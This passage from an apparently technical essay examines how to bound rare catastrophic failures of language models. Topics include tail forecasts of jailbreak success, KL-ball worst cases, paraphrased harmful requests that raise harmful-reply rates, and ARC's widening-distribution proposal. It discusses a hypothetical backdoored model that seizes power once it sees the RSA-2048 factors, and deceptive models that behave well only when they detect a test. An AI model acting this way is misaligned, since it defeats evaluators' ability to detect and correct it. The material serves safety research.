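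The method converts each prompt's failure probability p(x) into a score, −log(−log p(x)), which rises with p(x). It assumes that, in the far tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with the score. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it to higher scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log of the highest failure probability expected among them by the same factor.

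Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it would be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst prompt in a million would then have a failure probability of about 6.5%.

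Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with artificial requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

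Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because the model can compute that in a single pass. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that sampled replies repeatedly. Angell and colleagues present their estimator as a way to obtain the real per-prompt probabilities, which Jones and colleagues found took too much computation to measure.

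Angell and colleagues' own forecast uses the observed failure probabilities without extrapolating their tail. They generated 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 prompts, and used 30% of these to predict the worst failure probability among the rest. If F is the fraction of evaluated prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ as 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, but the method gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest failure probability already observed, however large n is. The test was also easy. If they split the prompts by individual rewrite, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the test group also had rewrites in the group used for prediction.

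Both forecasts assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study distribution shift and note that attackers may adapt to the model. Extending the tail also assumes that it continues smoothly. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that Jones and colleagues' forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low when the evaluation set misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate.

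Per-prompt estimates could also tighten the worst-case bound, although neither paper makes this connection. If the developer ships the model unchanged and only the prompts shift, each prompt's failure probability can serve as its graded loss in the dual. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1% and all the others have one in a million. The overall base probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At a radius of 0.1, the yes-or-no bound, which also allows for changes in the outputs, is 0.016. If only the prompts shift, the worst case is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 40 times lower, because even the riskiest prompts fail only 1% of the time.

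This improvement depends on knowing the riskiest prompts. If one prompt in a million always caused a failure and the evaluation set missed it, the overall base probability would rise only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the true worst case at the same radius would be at least 0.012, more than 30 times the bound the developer calculated.

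## How much shift the ball must cover, and what it cannot cover

A worst-case bound applies only to shifts inside the ball, so the developer needs some idea of how large real shifts are. Angell and colleagues made some of the few relevant measurements when they tested how much a chatbot's chance of giving a harmful answer changes when somebody rewords the question.

### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

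Grok-3, a language model made by xAI, wrote 25 paraphrases of each harmful request in the benchmark. Nobody searched for wordings that would defeat safety training. Grok-3 was chosen because it refuses such tasks less often than comparable models, but it still declined four of the 313 requests on biosecurity grounds. Importance sampling then provided an estimate of how often each paraphrase leads to a harmful reply.

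Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the paper's estimates for two requests on three models, for the original wording and for the most harmful of 25 rewrites of each. The last column, kl(q||p), is calculated from these estimates and gives the smallest radius at which a KL ball around the replies to the original could include the change.

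| Request | Model | Original | Worst rewrite | Least radius in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.028 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | infinite |
| Spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 3.85 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 3.14 |

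The required radius depends mostly on the final probability, not on the factor of increase. A 300-million-fold increase to 0.15% requires only 0.028 nats, while a 2,250-fold increase to 45% requires 3.14. A ball of radius 0.1 could include the first two changes but none of those for the second request. A radius of 3.85 covers all five finite rows, but the worst-case probability is then 32% for a request with p = 10⁻⁶ and still 15% for one with p = 10⁻¹².

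The actual divergences are larger than these figures because the formula counts only the change in the overall share of harmful replies. A reworded question also changes how the model phrases its harmless replies and refusals. A developer with the model's weights could estimate the full divergence by sampling replies to the rewrite, dividing each reply's probability given the rewrite by its probability given the original, and averaging the logs of these ratios.

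The table also shows the highest of 25 noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing 100 plain replies per prompt for 100 of the requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests led to at least one harmful reply, compared with 61% of the worst rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B, so the rewrites really are more dangerous. Some of them also ask for something slightly different. For example, one original request describes a credit card dispute as a way to trick a store into giving a refund, and the rewrite drops the mention of trickery.

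Errors in the low estimates matter less. If Phi-4's true probability for the first request were 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻¹², the least radius would fall only from 0.028 to 0.0095. The exception is Qwen's estimate of zero. The true probability is almost certainly positive, because ordinary sampling gives every token some chance. If it is between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, the least radius is between 3.5 and 1.5 nats. But a developer who treats the estimate of zero as exact will report a worst-case probability of zero at every radius, even though one rewording of the request gets a harmful reply about one time in seven.

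These radii apply to balls around the replies to one prompt, not to balls over prompts. If P contains only the original wording, every rewrite is infinitely far away. If P chooses equally among the original and its 25 rewrites, a distribution that always sends the worst one is log(26), or 3.3 nats, from P. For the second request on Phi-4, the base probability would then be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%. Ordinary testing would find a failure that common, so adding the rewrites to P helps more than enlarging the ball around the original.

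### Long conversations use up the radius

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole conversations is the sum, over all token positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions. Making an event with probability p = 10⁻⁹ certain requires a divergence of log(1/p), or 20.7 nats. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.021 nats per token, roughly the effect of raising one token's probability from 50% to 60% at each position.

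Suppose next month's users write a little differently, by an average of 0.021 nats per token, which may not change the real failure rate. For 1,000-token conversations, a ball large enough to include the new traffic also includes a distribution under which a one-in-a-billion failure always happens. With the same drift per token, the worst-case failure probability is 12% for 100-token conversations and 1.3% for 10-token conversations.

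In principle, the developer could ignore most of this drift, but only if they already knew what makes the model fail. If a short summary of the conversation, such as its topic and the tools in use, determines whether the model fails, only the summary's distribution matters. Its divergence is never larger than that of the full text and may be far smaller.

### When independent draws can shift together

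Divergence also accumulates across separate draws, such as different conversations or the successes and failures of several safeguards. Blanchet, Dolan and Lam (2014), in *Robust Rare-Event Performance Analysis with Natural Non-Convex Constraints*, study a KL ball around the joint distribution of n independent draws from the same distribution. If the draws all shift by the same amount and stay independent, the total divergence is n times the divergence of one draw. But a ball of that radius also contains distributions with dependent draws, and the worst case is one of these.

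In the earlier example with six safeguards, the KL ball just large enough to include a shift from 0.1 to 0.12 in each failure probability gave a worst case in which all six fail together 0.19% of the time. The probability is that high because the worst-case distribution makes the failures correlated. If the safeguards must stay independent and equally reliable, no distribution in the ball raises their failure probabilities above 0.12. The worst case is then 0.12⁶, or 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 600 times lower.

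Blanchet and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They consider the event that the average of n draws lands in a region away from its expected value. The probability of this event falls exponentially as n grows. If the joint radius grows more slowly than n, the worst case over the ball approaches the ratio ρ/log(1/p). This ratio cannot fall faster than about 1/n as long as the radius stays above a fixed positive value. They conclude that a modeller who estimates P from data and relies on the ball alone would need a sample size exponential in n for an accurate answer.

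In Blanchet and colleagues' first numerical test, each draw is the number of heads in ten tosses. The base distribution assumes a fair coin, the true chance of heads is 55%, and the event is an average above 8. With ten draws, the event requires more than 80 heads in 100 tosses. Its probability is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the fair coin and 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ for the true one. A joint ball just large enough to include the true coin has a radius of 0.5 nats and gives a worst-case probability of about 2.8%. In this test, and in another where they estimated the base distribution from 300 observations, Blanchet and colleagues got a worst case much closer to the true probability by requiring the draws to be independent.

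That requirement makes the problem harder to solve. A mixture of two independent sequences is generally not independent, so the allowed distributions no longer form a convex set and the dual doesn't apply. Blanchet and colleagues instead look for the single-draw distribution H under which the event's probability shrinks most slowly as n grows. For an average above a, the rate of decay is

the maximum over θ of θa − log E_H[exp(θX)]

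where X is one draw. The second term is the log-normaliser from the dual, with H in place of P. Minimising this rate over the ball is again a convex problem. The answer gives the correct exponential rate for large n. Also, exp(−n × the minimised rate) is an upper bound on the worst case for every n, though the true value may be well below it.

This doesn't help with long texts, because the tokens in a reply depend on one another. Independence is more plausible across conversations with unrelated users, but it fails if a jailbreak spreads online or one attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times. A developer who only wants the failure probability of a single conversation can avoid the issue by defining P over one conversation instead of a month of them.

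### A trigger that the base distribution never produces

A model may also fail only on prompts that P never produces. A LessWrong post by a former Alignment Research Center researcher describes an example that it credits to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a public 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until it sees those primes, which it could recognise by multiplying them, and then try to seize power.

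If P is last month's traffic, then p = 0 and the worst case over every KL ball is zero, which is correct for the distributions in the ball. But once somebody publishes the primes, the model can fail in every conversation that mentions them. The new traffic has infinite KL divergence from P, so neither a larger radius nor more samples from P will help. Balls based on total variation or reversed KL would include such traffic, but their bounds are the same for every model with p = 0, whether or not it has a hidden trigger.

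### Widening the base distribution

The Alignment Research Center proposes to remedy this by changing P instead of the ball. Testers would construct a distribution "wide enough" to give at least a tiny probability to any input that could occur in deployment, then estimate the probability of catastrophe under that distribution.

Let D be the deployment distribution, and suppose P gives every outcome at least ε times the probability that D gives it. Adding up over the outcomes in A gives P(A) ≥ ε × D(A), so

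D(A) ≤ p/ε

This is the capped-ratio bound with a cap of 1/ε. If ε is 10⁻⁹, guaranteeing a deployment risk of at most 0.001 requires a base probability of at most 10⁻¹².

The same condition implies that the KL divergence of D from P is at most log(1/ε), or 20.7 nats. If a developer used a KL ball of that radius instead, the worst-case probability for p = 10⁻¹² would be 0.77. The guarantee of 0.001 depends on the limit on every individual ratio.

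Showing that p is below 10⁻¹² would be difficult. Plain sampling would require about three trillion prompts without a failure. Parulekar and Liu and Yang and colleagues tested their estimators against known probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁹.

The other difficulty is that ε shrinks quickly with length. Suppose P is a text generator that gives each token at least half its deployment probability. After 30 tokens, the guaranteed value of ε is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. To keep that guarantee over 1,000 tokens, the generator must give each token at least about 98% of its deployment probability. A uniform distribution over all possible prompts gives every prompt some probability, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, the guaranteed ε is only about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

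In its essay on tail risk, the Center gives "a few rough ideas" for widening P. One is to add noise to the training inputs, which in the extreme case makes the distribution uniform. The Center warns that the catastrophic inputs this produces may be highly unrealistic, though making a model safer on random inputs might still make it safer in practice. Unrealistic inputs could also make a model look worse than it is, if gibberish prompts cause most of its measured failures.

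The other idea is to use the red team, the people who search for inputs that make the model misbehave. They might have another AI system modify ordinary prompts or write new ones, and any such process defines a distribution over prompts. Even if the red team usually finds nothing, its process has some small probability of producing a catastrophic input. A good estimator could measure that probability without waiting for the red team to find one.

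Neither idea solves the RSA-2048 case. A process that fills prompts with random digits would produce one of the two primes with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸. An exact calculation could distinguish the dangerous model from a safe one, but even an error far smaller than any existing estimator's would hide the difference.

Hilton mentioned in his talk that testers might get round this by describing a distribution they can't sample from. For a hash function, they could specify "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" even if they can't find one. They could also specify prompts containing the correct factors of RSA-2048. Importance sampling couldn't use such a distribution, so the estimate would have to come from the model's internals. The testers would also still have to think of this particular puzzle. The Center acknowledges that testers can't tell whether the model fails on an input they don't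 know about or can't construct.

### Why the estimates may be out of reach

The LessWrong post expresses doubt that anybody can produce the estimates this plan needs. One objection is that the probability of failure on a realistic distribution of prompts can depend on correlations in what people write, which studying the model may not reveal. Suppose an analysis of the model's internals shows that it fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. The probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹² if the properties are independent, but 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher, if they always occur together.

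How much this matters depends on the bound. At a KL radius of 0.1, the two values of p give worst cases of 0.5% and 2.6%. Under the p/ε guarantee with ε = 10⁻⁹, the first value gives a limit of 0.8%, while the second gives no useful limit.

Testers can avoid the unknown correlations by writing down an artificial distribution, but it must be realistic and include the trigger. The former researcher expects that making it realistic will itself be very hard. It is harder still to predict that a model may misbehave somewhere on a distribution without being able to name an input on which it would. Testers also can't calculate ε unless they know how deployment traffic differs from the artificial prompts.

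The most serious objection in the post is that estimation may be infeasible even when the distribution is simple. An example is the probability that ChatGPT, when sent ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. The prompt distribution is fully specified, but there are countless unlikely paths to that ending. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

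The post presents training as a more promising use of the estimate. An attacker would look for distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and training would then lower the estimate. The estimate wouldn't need to equal the deployment risk, but it would need to be reliable. Otherwise, training could lower the estimate without making the model safer.

### The Center's case for trying

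The Center agrees that accurate estimation is infeasible in general, since it is at least NP-hard, but argues that detecting deliberate misbehaviour doesn't require accuracy. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model, which behaves well only when it detects a test, would sometimes fail to detect one and take a catastrophic action deliberately. Its failure rate on a wide distribution should therefore be far higher than the benign model's, even if both are tiny. Comparing these rates would let testers choose between models, but the p/ε guarantee still depends on the actual value of p.

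The Center uses logic formulas to illustrate what a "good enough" estimate could be. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a random assignment of true and false satisfies one such clause with probability 7/8. Treating 100 clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that a random assignment satisfies them all. This estimate is reasonable if someone chose the formula at random, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula because many assignments satisfy it. The Center hopes to correct for this by building up the estimate alongside training, using the same information that shaped the model.

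The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) estimates how much sampling one can avoid by multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions, as in Hilton's example of the three neurons. If a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would take about 10¹⁸ draws to find it, but the Center says that three million draws are enough to estimate the conditions separately. That number is optimistic, because a million draws per condition give one expected hit each, which leaves about a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears and the product is zero. Even 100 million draws per condition would total only 300 million, far fewer than 10¹⁸.

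The Center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a reasonably short explanation. Given that explanation, an algorithm could reason from the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. In another version, finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network. Hilton said that for some networks, such as those with hidden backdoors, the algorithm may need someone to point out the structure.

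Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough to estimate rare events. If p is 10⁻⁶, an algorithm that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹². For an algorithm given the time needed to draw 10,000 samples, the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰, so the zero estimate is well within the limit. Rare-event estimation therefore depends on doing substantially better than sampling on trained networks. The Center expects that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do this, because trained networks have more structure to exploit.

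So far, the evidence comes mainly from untrained networks. The LessWrong post doesn't cover the 2026 algorithm by Wu and colleagues for wide random networks. They suggest that training on such estimates could one day produce a model that avoids a dangerous event it has never encountered. The Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

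The Center also uses the model's own knowledge as a standard. If a deceptive model expects to see the factors of RSA-2048 one day, the estimate should reflect that expectation, but it needn't include correlations that the model itself doesn't know about. The former researcher finds this reasonable but, after a year at the Center, still can't explain what it means to know as much as the training process does. If it means extracting a probability that the model uses in its own plans, then the problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows when it may conceal it. The Center also describes the two problems as closely related, and nobody has solved either.
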